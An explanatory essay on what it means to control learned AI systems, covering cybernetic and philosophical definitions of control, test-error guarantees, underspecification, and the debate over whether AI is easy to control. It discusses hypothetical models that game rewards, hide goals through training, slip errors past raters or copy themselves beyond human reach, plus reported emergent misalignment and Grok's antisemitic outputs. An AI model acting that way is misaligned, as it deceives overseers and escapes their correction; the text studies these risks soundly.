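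Corrections can also be too weak. If the heater can add at most three degrees an hour, it can keep the room at 20° only while the outdoor temperature is at least 5°. Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, generalised this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are nine possible faults, an operator has three possible responses, and any given response leads to a different result for each fault. Each response can then produce the desired result for at most one fault, so the operator can get that result for at most three of the nine.

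Being in control of something also depends on speed and timing. Chin and colleagues mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

A public chatbot receives many more kinds of message than its operator could ever prepare for, but the operator can still deal with thousands of unforeseen problems by switching it off. Ashby's law allows this because switching the system off gives much the same result for nearly every problem, whereas the example with nine faults assumed that a response gives a different result for each fault. An operator with only an off-switch can prevent bad results, if somebody notices the problem in time, but can't get the good results that were the reason for having the chatbot.

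### Getting the states one wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a simpler definition in *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will. In his definition, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. This resembles controllability, but it leaves out states that are abnormal for B or that A doesn't want. A rider can control a horse without being able to make it fly or deciding where each hoof lands. A rider who can get the horse to walk and trot, but not to stop, has only partial control.

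By this definition Graham controlled his spam filter quite well, since he could make it stricter or more lenient by moving the cut-off. Large language models are harder to judge because their normal states include many different behaviours. A developer might easily get a model to answer in French but be unable to ensure that it never gives a confident wrong answer. Whether someone controls a model therefore depends on which states they want it to be in.

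### Responding to the right reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from the debate about autonomous weapons. They wanted a definition of control that excludes someone who merely presses a button whenever a light comes on, and they proposed two necessary conditions.

They call one condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if the reasons or the facts were different. Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. More photographs of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

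If the program had learned to look at the animals' faces instead of the snow, it might have tracked the right thing, even though nobody had told it to. So the fault wasn't that it learned what to look at without being told. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work by probabilities, and suggest setting a threshold for how reliable the tracking has to be for a given purpose.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. In one of their cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody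 meets the condition, and on their account this is how a responsibility gap can arise.

How hard tracing is for a learned model depends on what counts as understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require people to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, much of which could be learned by testing it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions to scientific research and sets a stricter standard, under which tracing fails if people can't understand how the behaviour unfolds. Most large models would probably fail the stricter standard. Whether a model meets the looser one depends on how well people have tested it for its intended use.

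For agents, both conditions become harder to meet. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. For example, an agent told to book the cheapest flight to a wedding might choose one that arrives a day late. Adding a human supervisor may not help much. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person doesn't guarantee that the person is effective, particularly if the system works much faster than people can.

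Meaningful human control doesn't make a system good. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, still has meaningful control of it.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues complain that people who write about losing control of AI often don't say what control is. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun would come up anyway. Someone whose plan is to win the lottery isn't in control, because even a win would be luck. The paper doesn't fix a general standard of reliability, so people have to choose one that suits the goal. An engineer, for instance, might want a machine to be working 95% of the time.

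On this definition, control is mainly about whether people get what they want, and commanding a particular object is only a means to that end. For example, a farmer who has an excellent harvest but can't cook will still be hungry.

The paper sets out four requirements, and often illustrates them with a delivery company. The company must be able to set and change goals, for instance by rerouting parcels when a road closes. It also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. Third, it needs requisite variety, which includes being willing to use the capacity it has. If somebody limits a heater that could cope with a blizzard to half power to save fuel, the room will get cold just as it would with a weak heater.

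Finally, the goals of the parts have to be aligned closely enough with the goals of the whole. A driver who steals a truck full of parcels may be in control of the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery. Drivers don't have to share all of the company's goals, and they can have other goals, such as learning the guitar, as long as these don't interfere with deliveries.

These requirements can conflict. Drivers with more freedom can deal with more situations, but they also have more ways to work against the company. Similarly, when a company uses a learned model as an agent, more tools and permissions let the model handle more problems but also do more damage. The company can usually change the agent's instructions, read its logs and withdraw it, so the company may have little trouble meeting most of the requirements. Alignment is harder, because training may have led the model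 to pursue something slightly different from what the company wants. For example, a model trained on customers' ratings could learn to please customers at the company's expense.

### Who has control, and at what level?

Chin and colleagues also argue that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goals. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep at every moment. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost control of the ship and his own life. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but achieved their more important goals of staying alive and reaching America.

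In the same way, the manufacturer of Matthias's adaptive lift can control overall waiting times while the stranded executive has lost control over getting to a meeting, because they are different people with different goals. With chatbots, one person's control can reduce another's. If users can get a model to produce any text at all, they have more control over its output, and a developer who wanted it to refuse certain requests has less.

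The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" more narrowly than Chin and colleagues do. They summarise the report's meaning as AI systems operating outside human control. The report lists reliability problems separately, although it classes both as malfunctions. A chatbot that misinforms a few customers would therefore normally be a reliability problem in the report, whereas Chin and colleagues could say that the company had lost some control over one of its goals.

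A system can also be out of control under the official definition but not under the broader one. An AI system that copied itself to a server nobody needed, and could not be stopped, would be outside human control even if everyone still achieved their other goals. Conversely, Chin and colleagues point out that a flood of AI-written submissions can overwhelm research journals. The editors would then lose control of reviewing, even if every model had done what its user asked. The official definition is better for identifying systems that have escaped control, and the broader one for finding out which human activities AI has disrupted. But under the broader definition people lose control of things all the time, with or without AI, so a loss of control isn't necessarily alarming.

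Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee the more radical position that we never had control and so can't lose it. Lee (2021) does say this in *Are We Losing Control?*, but about the direction of technology as a whole. Lee, an engineer, compares software to the fishing boats of Brittany. Boatbuilders copied the boats that came back, so the sea in effect determined which designs survived. Software engineers similarly introduce variations, and their tools, their users and the surrounding culture largely determine which ones succeed. Lee also calls it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything.

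Yet Lee thinks that people can still nudge technology, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. If people can nudge a supertanker to where they want it to go, they control it by both Dennett's definition and that of Chin and colleagues. Lee's conclusion follows only if control means deliberately designing the outcome from the top down. Humanity may lack that kind of control over technology in general, but that is not a reason to think that a company can't control a particular model.

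### Managing without dictating

None of these accounts requires the controller to dictate every step. The manager of the delivery company doesn't tell drivers when to brake, and would do a worse job by trying. By Dennett's definition, the manager is in control if the trucks go where they are supposed to go. The manager gets feedback from delivery records and complaints, and can respond by changing routes, bonuses or staff. The drivers track the manager's reasons when they stop for a child in the road without waiting for instructions. The manager's control depends on the drivers working out many of the steps themselves.

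The comparison with a driver is good evidence that people can control something without dictating what it does, but it doesn't show that a learned model is as manageable as a driver, or that any given model is under control. Drivers know what a child is, and don't want to lose their jobs or go to prison. Managers also know from long experience what mistakes people make, but a model's mistakes may be different.

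Some requirements of control, such as reacting in time and having an off-switch, have little to do with learning. A learned model is more likely to cause trouble when people need to work out what to change to get the behaviour they want, because a large model usually has no single rule that a programmer could edit. A learned model can also fail at tracking by giving the right answers for the wrong reasons, as the wolf program did. Tracing can fail if nobody understands the model well enough, whereas a hand-written program at least had an author who knew what each rule was for.

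Learning doesn't make these failures inevitable, as Graham's filter and the modular addition network show. The risk is much greater for a general-purpose agent, because it may meet situations that nobody tested and act before anyone checks what it is doing. People can reduce the risk by giving a system a narrower job or a simpler environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had a lane to itself.

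## Is this anything more than ordinary statistical learning?

Suppose a school nurse measures three children aged 5, 7 and 9, finds that they are 111, 120 and 135 cm tall, and wants a straight line that predicts height from age. Least squares, the standard method, gives the line with the smallest total squared error. The slope of that line is

sum of (age − mean age) × (height − mean height), divided by the sum of (age − mean age)²

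The mean age is 7 and the mean height is 122 cm, so the slope is (−2 × −11 + 0 × −2 + 2 × 13) / (4 + 0 + 4) = 48/8, or 6 cm a year. The line also has to pass through the two means, which makes it

height = 80 + 6 × age

The nurse chose the children, the straight line and the squared error, but a calculation produced the 80 and the 6. Nobody calls a regression line out of human control for that reason, and training sets a neural network's numbers in much the same way.

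### The case that nothing is new

If a system were out of control simply because a search found its solution, the nurse's line would be out of control too. Someone who thinks the debate is overblown can go further and say that a large network is the same kind of thing as the line, only with more parameters.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, supplies much of the technical support for this view. People often point out that large networks can memorise random labels and still do well on real data, which seems to defy the textbook warning against models that fit their training data perfectly. Wilson gets the same behaviour from a polynomial with powers of x up to 150. The trick is to add a penalty that grows with the power:

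loss = misfit to the data + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …, with γ greater than 1

Here wⱼ is the number that multiplies xʲ. If the data lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through every point, but the straight line has the smallest penalty. The polynomial is also flexible enough to fit pure noise. Inductive bias is a training method's tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Wilson argues that large networks have a similar bias towards simple solutions, and that adding parameters often strengthens it, although researchers don't yet know why.

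Every learning method needs some bias of this kind. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that for every pattern a method learns well, there is another that it learns terribly, as Dunietz's article in Nautilus explains. Engineers who choose a method therefore also choose which patterns it will learn badly, whether they are fitting a line or training a neural network.

Sometimes a neural network predicts no better than ordinary regression. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. Ordinary regression had a normalised error of 0.5751, while twelve kinds of neural network had average errors between 0.5747 and 0.5905. A regression on a few hand-picked averages of past fluctuations had the lowest error, 0.5671.

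### What a test guarantees about any solution

A theorem also supports the deflationary view, because people can find out how often a model is wrong without knowing anything about how it works. They test it on n new cases, scoring each mistake 1 and each correct answer 0. The average score is the measured error. The true error is the average score they would get over all the cases the same source could supply.

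In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far apart the two are likely to be. For any margin ε,

probability that measured and true error differ by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, is short. Let D be the number of mistakes in the test minus the number one would expect from the true error. For any positive λ, D is at least nε exactly when e^(λD) is at least e^(λnε). A positive quantity reaches a given threshold with a probability no greater than its mean divided by the threshold, so the chance of this is at most the mean of e^(λD) divided by e^(λnε). Because the cases are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one for each case. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), because every score lies between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most

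e^(nλ²/8 − λnε)

This is smallest when λ = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²). The same argument applies to too few mistakes, so the full result has a factor of 2 in front.

To get a margin that holds with 95% confidence, set 2e^(−2nε²) equal to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases, the margin of error is √(3.689/20,000), or 0.0136. If a model gets 5% of the test cases wrong, its true error is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. A margin one tenth as wide would take a million cases.

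This formula includes neither the number of parameters nor the training method. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the result for a trained network by treating it as fixed before anyone draws the test cases. The margin would be the same for a hand-written program or a human expert. This is a serious problem for the argument that people can't control what they don't understand. The owner of Matthias's adaptive lift, for example, could learn how often it strands people without knowing why.

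### Why the same formula fails for training data

The guarantee doesn't apply to the cases used in training, because training picks a model for doing well on them. The lecture notes illustrate this with a program that guesses from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If the program can use any rule, it can memorise the students it has seen and get every one right. But if it has seen at most half the students, it can only guess about the others, so it will be wrong at least a quarter of the time overall.

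When there is a fixed list of M candidate models, the repair is simple. Allow each candidate a 0.05/M chance of looking misleadingly good, and the chance that any of them does is at most 0.05. With 95% confidence, every candidate on the list then satisfies

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(M/0.05) / 2n)

With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for one candidate, 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million. The first figure is below 1.36 because this version only guards against underestimating the error. A company can therefore compare many models on one test without widening the margin much, as long as it fixes the list of models beforehand.

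Using test results to make new models can quickly make the test scores misleading. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a procedure that generates random predictors, keeps those that happen to beat 50% on the test, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 random predictors and 10,000 yes-or-no cases, the vote would score about 57% on that test and 50% on new cases. The textbook presents this kind of failure as a worst case.

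A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each is also one of a finite list, but that list has 2 to the power of 16 billion entries. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Even with ten million independent training examples, the formula gives a margin of about 2,350 percentage points, although no error rate can exceed 100%. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds often exceed 100% for deep networks. Such bounds are true but useless, because they allow for every network that training could conceivably have produced, including all those that memorise their training examples.

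Wilson's preferred bound accounts for inductive bias by replacing ln M with ln(1/P), where P is a weight that is assigned to each solution before seeing the data. Simpler solutions get larger weights. If a trained network fits the data well and can be compressed into a small file, the margin is small. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

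Useful bounds are harder to get for language models. The words in a document depend on one another, so the simple versions of these bounds have to count documents. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and compressing a model enough to get a meaningful bound makes it perform much worse. They instead count tokens, the word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. In their worked example, the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 units above a training loss of about 2, while random guessing would give about 11. That is a real guarantee for a model of this size, but a loose one. It also covers only predicting the next token after passages from the training text, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot gives good advice. For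 most practical purposes, a separate test is far more informative.

### Where the guarantee stops

The test guarantee holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on. Even then, it covers only the average of whatever the testers scored.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is later used on. It is an old statistical problem that affects even simple models. For a 40-year-old, the nurse's line predicts a height of 80 + 6 × 40 = 320 cm. The lecture notes give the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, where its accuracy might fall dramatically. The nurse would notice her line's mistake at once, because she can see the whole line and knows that adults aren't three metres tall. But nobody can look over all the answers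 of a large network, and its users may not realise that they have left the range people tested.

Rare errors can also be a problem when they are serious. If a chatbot gets through 10,000 independent test conversations without a dangerous answer, the testers can be 95% confident that it gives one in fewer than about 3 conversations in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that still allows for nearly 300 dangerous answers. Testers can't solve this just by giving serious errors a higher score, because Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the scores. If the worst mistake scores 1,000 times as high as an ordinary one, the margin on the average score goes from 0.0136 to 13.6, which may be much larger than the average itself. Collecting dangerous cases on purpose is a good way to find failures, but it doesn't show how often they will happen in ordinary use.

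People can also measure the wrong thing. If testers count a thumbs-up from the user as a success, 10,000 ratings give a good estimate of how often users will be pleased, but not of how often the answers are true. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the critics' case that competition over test scores makes the scores less meaningful, because researchers build models that exploit quirks in the test data. The nurse's line could also be fitted to a badly chosen objective, but it has only two parameters to adjust. A large model has many more ways to raise its score without doing what people wanted, a problem researchers call specification gaming.

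Agents cause a further difficulty because their actions affect which cases they meet next. Suppose developers test an agent on recordings of experts at work and find that it picks the right next step 99% of the time. If mistakes were independent, it would complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). But after its first mistake, the agent may be in a situation that no expert ever got into, where the 99% figure doesn't apply. The recordings can't show whether it would then make matters worse or notice the mistake and fix it.

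An agent trained to copy people can also match the recordings for the wrong reasons. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites 2019 experiments in which de Haan and colleagues found this and used targeted interventions to identify which causes mattered. For example, a driving model might learn to brake whenever the dashboard brake light is on. It would match the recordings nearly all the time but be bad at deciding when to start braking.

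Developers can recover the guarantee by treating a whole task as one test case. If they run the agent on 10,000 independent tasks and count its failures, the margin is again 1.4 points, however complicated its plans were. This is expensive, and it works only if the test environment closely matches the real one. It also works badly if people adapt to the system. Spammers can change their messages once they learn what gets through a filter, so even a simple classifier can change the kind of cases it later receives.

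### Same test score, different behaviour

Two models with the same error on a good test may still behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly at Google, studied this on a large scale in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same system repeatedly, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). They checked that the copies did about equally well on the standard test, then compared them on stress tests made of unusual or altered cases. If all the copies had got worse by the same amount, the cause could have been a mismatch between the training data and the new task. Differences between the copies would mean that the training hadn't determined how they would behave on those cases.

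Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the pixelated one. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, was much more accurate on the altered images. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

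The copies made different mistakes even on ordinary images. Two copies of ResNet-50 typically disagreed on 16% of the images in the standard test, and on 51% of a set of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual settings.

Medical and language systems had similar problems. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. There was some evidence that the accuracy of a model for skin conditions depended on the seed for one skin type, but the researchers had only 109 images for another. Hoeffding's margin for 109 cases is 13 points, so a test that is large overall can still be too small to measure accuracy for a particular group of patients. In a language task, copies of a model had nearly the same accuracy, but the correlation between their associations of jobs with gender and American employment statistics ranged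 from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data reward the wrong solution. They mention a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Any model that did as well as possible on those data would have used the ink, so a different seed would not have helped. With underspecification, some of the copies may be fine, but developers can't tell which ones from the standard test.

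Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues also give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate of transmission β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that rate. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But in the first, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second only 4.5%. They also made 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, using different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The models performed about equally well on British patients but varied far more on a "non-British" group.

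So a defender of the deflationary view could fairly reply that statisticians have always had this problem and deal with it by adding outside knowledge. Epidemiologists, for example, can study patients directly to find out how long they stay infectious. Adding outside knowledge is easier when a model has two parameters and each describes something real.

### Does the procedure matter if the answers agree?

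The copies in these experiments gave different answers. Zhong and colleagues, who found the "Clock" and "Pizza" procedures for modular addition, studied networks that reached the same answers by different methods. They added a setting that ran from 0, where the attention mechanism was constant, to 1, where it worked fully, and trained many networks at settings in between. Low settings mostly led to Pizza and high ones to Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came at a higher setting.

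Many networks did something else. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on the validation set arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was about 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers mostly left for future study. McCracken and colleagues see a single algorithm behind both Clock and Pizza, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which is an ancient method for identifying a number from its remainders.

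None of this matters much to somebody who only wants correct sums, because a person can check all 3,481 (59 × 59) possible questions. Different procedures become a practical problem when there are too many possible questions to check, since they may give different answers on untested ones.

In a recent example, Cortesi and colleagues trained each of twelve kinds of forecasting network 13 times and tested them on 564,795 held-out cases. In 59 of 66 comparisons, there was no statistically significant difference in average error. They then changed only the optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters, keeping the starting parameters, the data and its order the same. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from networks trained with different optimisers were at least 1.3 times as far apart as predictions from repeated runs with either one. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical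 forecasting error, but the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Portfolios based on the forecasts had similar returns for their risk before trading costs, but the amount of trading they required varied by up to 58%.

The evidence for language models is more mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions moved closer together again, but the smaller models' never did. The models also agreed more reliably about common words than about rare ones. This suggests that scale may reduce underspecification, though perhaps least for unusual material, where people also have the fewest tests. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that small language models with different seeds learned to interpret ambiguous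 words at a similar pace, but the components most involved were in different layers.

Training can also determine some behaviours but not others. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers used three different random seeds to train three versions of a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three always reasoned in Greek and at similar length, but their accuracy differed by more than the effect of any change the researchers tried to the data or training method.

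If a company tests one finished model thoroughly and then stops training it, it doesn't matter much that another random seed would have produced a different model. Underspecification matters more for companies that retrain as often as Cursor, because a good result for one version is only limited evidence about the next, at least for behaviour that neither the reward nor the standard tests cover.

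### What separates an agent from a regression line

The most obvious difference is size. Going from two parameters to billions is a change of degree, but it removes a useful check. The nurse can inspect every prediction her line will ever make and reject the absurd ones, while the developers of a large model have to rely on samples and whatever they can learn from its internals.

Large networks also learn their own features, the quantities that a model combines to get its answer. In a regression, people choose the features beforehand. The nurse, for example, chose age, and the calculation only determined how much it mattered. A network can learn that two photographs of faces turned at the same angle are alike, even if almost every pixel is different. Wilson thinks learning features is largely what sets neural networks apart, but notes that some other methods can also do it, so this too looks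 like a difference of degree. Learning features makes mistakes like the one with the surgical ink more likely, because nobody has to decide that ink is relevant.

A general-purpose model has many uses, some of which its developers never planned. Wilson mentions that language models trained only to complete text can make competitive forecasts from series of numbers. This range of uses makes the test guarantee harder to apply. The nurse knows that her test cases should come from children aged 5 to 9 at her school. A model that people use for law, medicine, programming and casual conversation has no single source of test cases, and the mix of uses changes as people find new things to do with it.

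Finally, an agent acts on the world, but so can a regression line if people connect it to a machine. A line that predicts how much heating a room needs and controls the heater affects the temperatures it will get as input next. It can only turn the heating up or down, though. An agent with a computer can combine commands into plans that nobody listed in advance, and each step can lead to situations that nobody tested. This is the nearest thing to a difference of kind between the two, and it comes more from what people let the system do than from the fact that it learned. A hand-written chess program also finds plans that its author never thought of, but it can only move chess pieces.

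## How far can people shape and inspect what training produces?

Developers can choose what a model learns from, retrain it if they dislike the result, give it instructions while it runs, and examine its internal workings. How much control this gives them depends on how precise the methods are and whether anyone notices when one goes wrong.

### The means of influence

Between training runs, developers can change the data and the objective. For instance, they can leave out material they don't want a model to learn from, or add examples of what they want it to learn. These changes affect the whole model, but only indirectly, through the search that training performs, so developers have to train the model to find out what effect they have.

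Most language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, which they call fine-tuning. Sometimes it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so developers ask people to compare two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. From many such comparisons they fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that

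chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A reward model scores answers so that one scoring a point higher than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one scoring three points higher should win 95%. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation, a shorter method, skips the reward model and makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Both methods favour whatever the people comparing the answers liked, including any mistakes they didn't spot.

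Giving a model instructions at run time takes the least work, since it changes no parameters, but the effects can be hard to foresee. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, describes what happened when Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk described adjusting the instructions without success, and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model.

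Researchers can also change a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Suppose they find a direction v, with length 1, that goes with some behaviour. They can strengthen or remove it:

strengthened activations = activations + strength × v

activations without v = activations − (activations · v) × v

If the activations are (3, 4) and the direction v is (1, 0), adding v with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4), and removing the original activations' component along v gives (0, 4). A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, and the hard part is finding a direction that affects the behaviour without damaging much else.

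Finally, developers can test a model and then withdraw or retrain it. This works well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer has let people download the parameters, it can publish a better version but can't take back the copies.

### "AI is easy to control"

In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that people have far more control over AI systems than over one another. Parents can reward, punish and set an example, but they can't see or directly change what goes on in a child's brain. Developers can read every number in a neural network, and gradient descent calculates how to change each parameter to bring the model's behaviour closer to what they want. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

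Belrose and Pope added that developers decide everything a model sees and can reset it after each experiment, so that it can't remember the last one or adapt to being tested, which no psychologist can do with a person. They thought human values would be easy for a model to learn, since children pick them up within a few years. They also expected each generation of controllable systems to help people control the next.

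Their boldest claim was that if an AI system were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would make it less likely to do so, because training could convert the circuitry behind the plot into something that improves performance.

Suppose a model predicts y = wx + vz, where z is 0 in every training example. The slope of the squared error with respect to v is 2 × error × z, which is always 0, so ordinary gradient descent never changes v, even though it can adjust that parameter. If v starts at 5, it stays at 5, and the first time z is 1 the prediction is off by 5. Weight decay, the pressure towards smaller parameters that Nanda and colleagues used in the modular addition network, would shrink v towards 0, which is roughly what Belrose and Pope expected to happen to a murder plot.

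But the plot might improve the system's performance in training. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, objected that a capable system could pursue almost any goal and still do well in training if it understood that it needed a high score to achieve that goal. Its planning would then improve the score, so gradient descent would strengthen the planning without any particular pressure to change the goal. Whether training tends to produce such a system depends on the inductive bias of the training process, which researchers don't understand well enough to settle the question by argument.

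### What the critics said, and the answers

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested that everyone should be able to accept two facts. Developers can view all of a language model's parameters and activations and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do with a brain. But if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain why it doesn't answer "banana", whereas aircraft engineers could soon explain why a plane tends to pitch left in low air pressure.

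In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Soares called access to the parameters a reason for hope, but thought slow progress in interpretability undermined it. He also worried that researchers who learned how models work would probably see how to make them more capable before they saw how to make them safe, and that somebody would make them more capable first.

Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay, and that its point was that an optimiser with access to a system's internals controls the system better than one without, even if the person using it doesn't know how the system works. This is a good answer to the objection that access isn't understanding, because a developer can fine-tune a model to answer in French without knowing where the model stores its knowledge of French.

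In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agreed that developers have big advantages over parents, but worried mainly that an optimiser still needs the right score to optimise. If people reward answers that look good to them, a clever enough model may learn to get subtle errors past them. Or suppose that in training a user presses a thumbs-up button exactly when the user is happy. The model could learn to value either the button or the happiness, and the training data give no basis for choosing between them. Better access to the parameters doesn't help, since it would only bring the model closer to the wrong target.

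Soares similarly expected a model to know what people want, but did not expect it to care by default. Pope replied that he and Belrose thought human values were easy for a model to connect to its decisions, not just that a model would know them, so it would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. Marks had too little confidence in anyone's understanding of inductive bias to treat such arguments as strong evidence.

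Byrnes also objected that the essay applied only to systems trained like current language models. A system that kept learning while in use, as people do, would no longer be the one its developers had tested. Belrose denied that the arguments depended on language models, and replied that developers could let a system learn in various environments to see how it changed, interrupt its reasoning, or return it to an earlier state. But developers would see only some of the ways the system might change, and a system in daily use for years would have a lot of time to change in others.

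In the same comments, Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, made a more specific objection to the hope that each generation will control the next. Greenblatt thought the argument worked if each generation could make the next share its goals. It wouldn't clearly work if each could only get useful work out of the next while keeping it from doing serious harm, since this kind of control might fail once the tasks became too hard for people to check.

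Byrnes was pessimistic partly because he expected powerful AI to be trained differently from current language models, and partly because he thought some people wouldn't control their AI even if there were an easy way to do it. A government that badly wants to win a war, or a company that wants better solar cells, may build a system that single-mindedly pursues that goal. Others may leave AI uncontrolled out of curiosity, or because they think it wrong to make AI systems subservient. Well-controlled systems might be able to protect everyone from the others, depending on things like regulation and whether attack is easier than defence.

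Byrnes is right that the essay doesn't deal with people who ignore the technique, and a technical argument can't bring the risk down to 1% if much of the risk comes from them. But the same would be true of powerful AI written by hand. This problem is a reason to doubt that humanity will control what developers build, but it leaves open whether a careful developer can control a learned model.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

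In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave an example of imprecise control. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 that the researchers had chosen in advance.

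When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the flaws in the code were not enough on their own to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would give a user bad code without saying so.

Researchers at OpenAI then looked for that character inside the model (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They reproduced the result and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding a model for wrong answers was enough too, even though a reward contains much less information than a written example.

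To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, or features, chosen from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature is meant to stand for something a person can recognise. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, strengthened each one in the original model, and identified the ten that most influenced misbehaviour. The strongest was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better.

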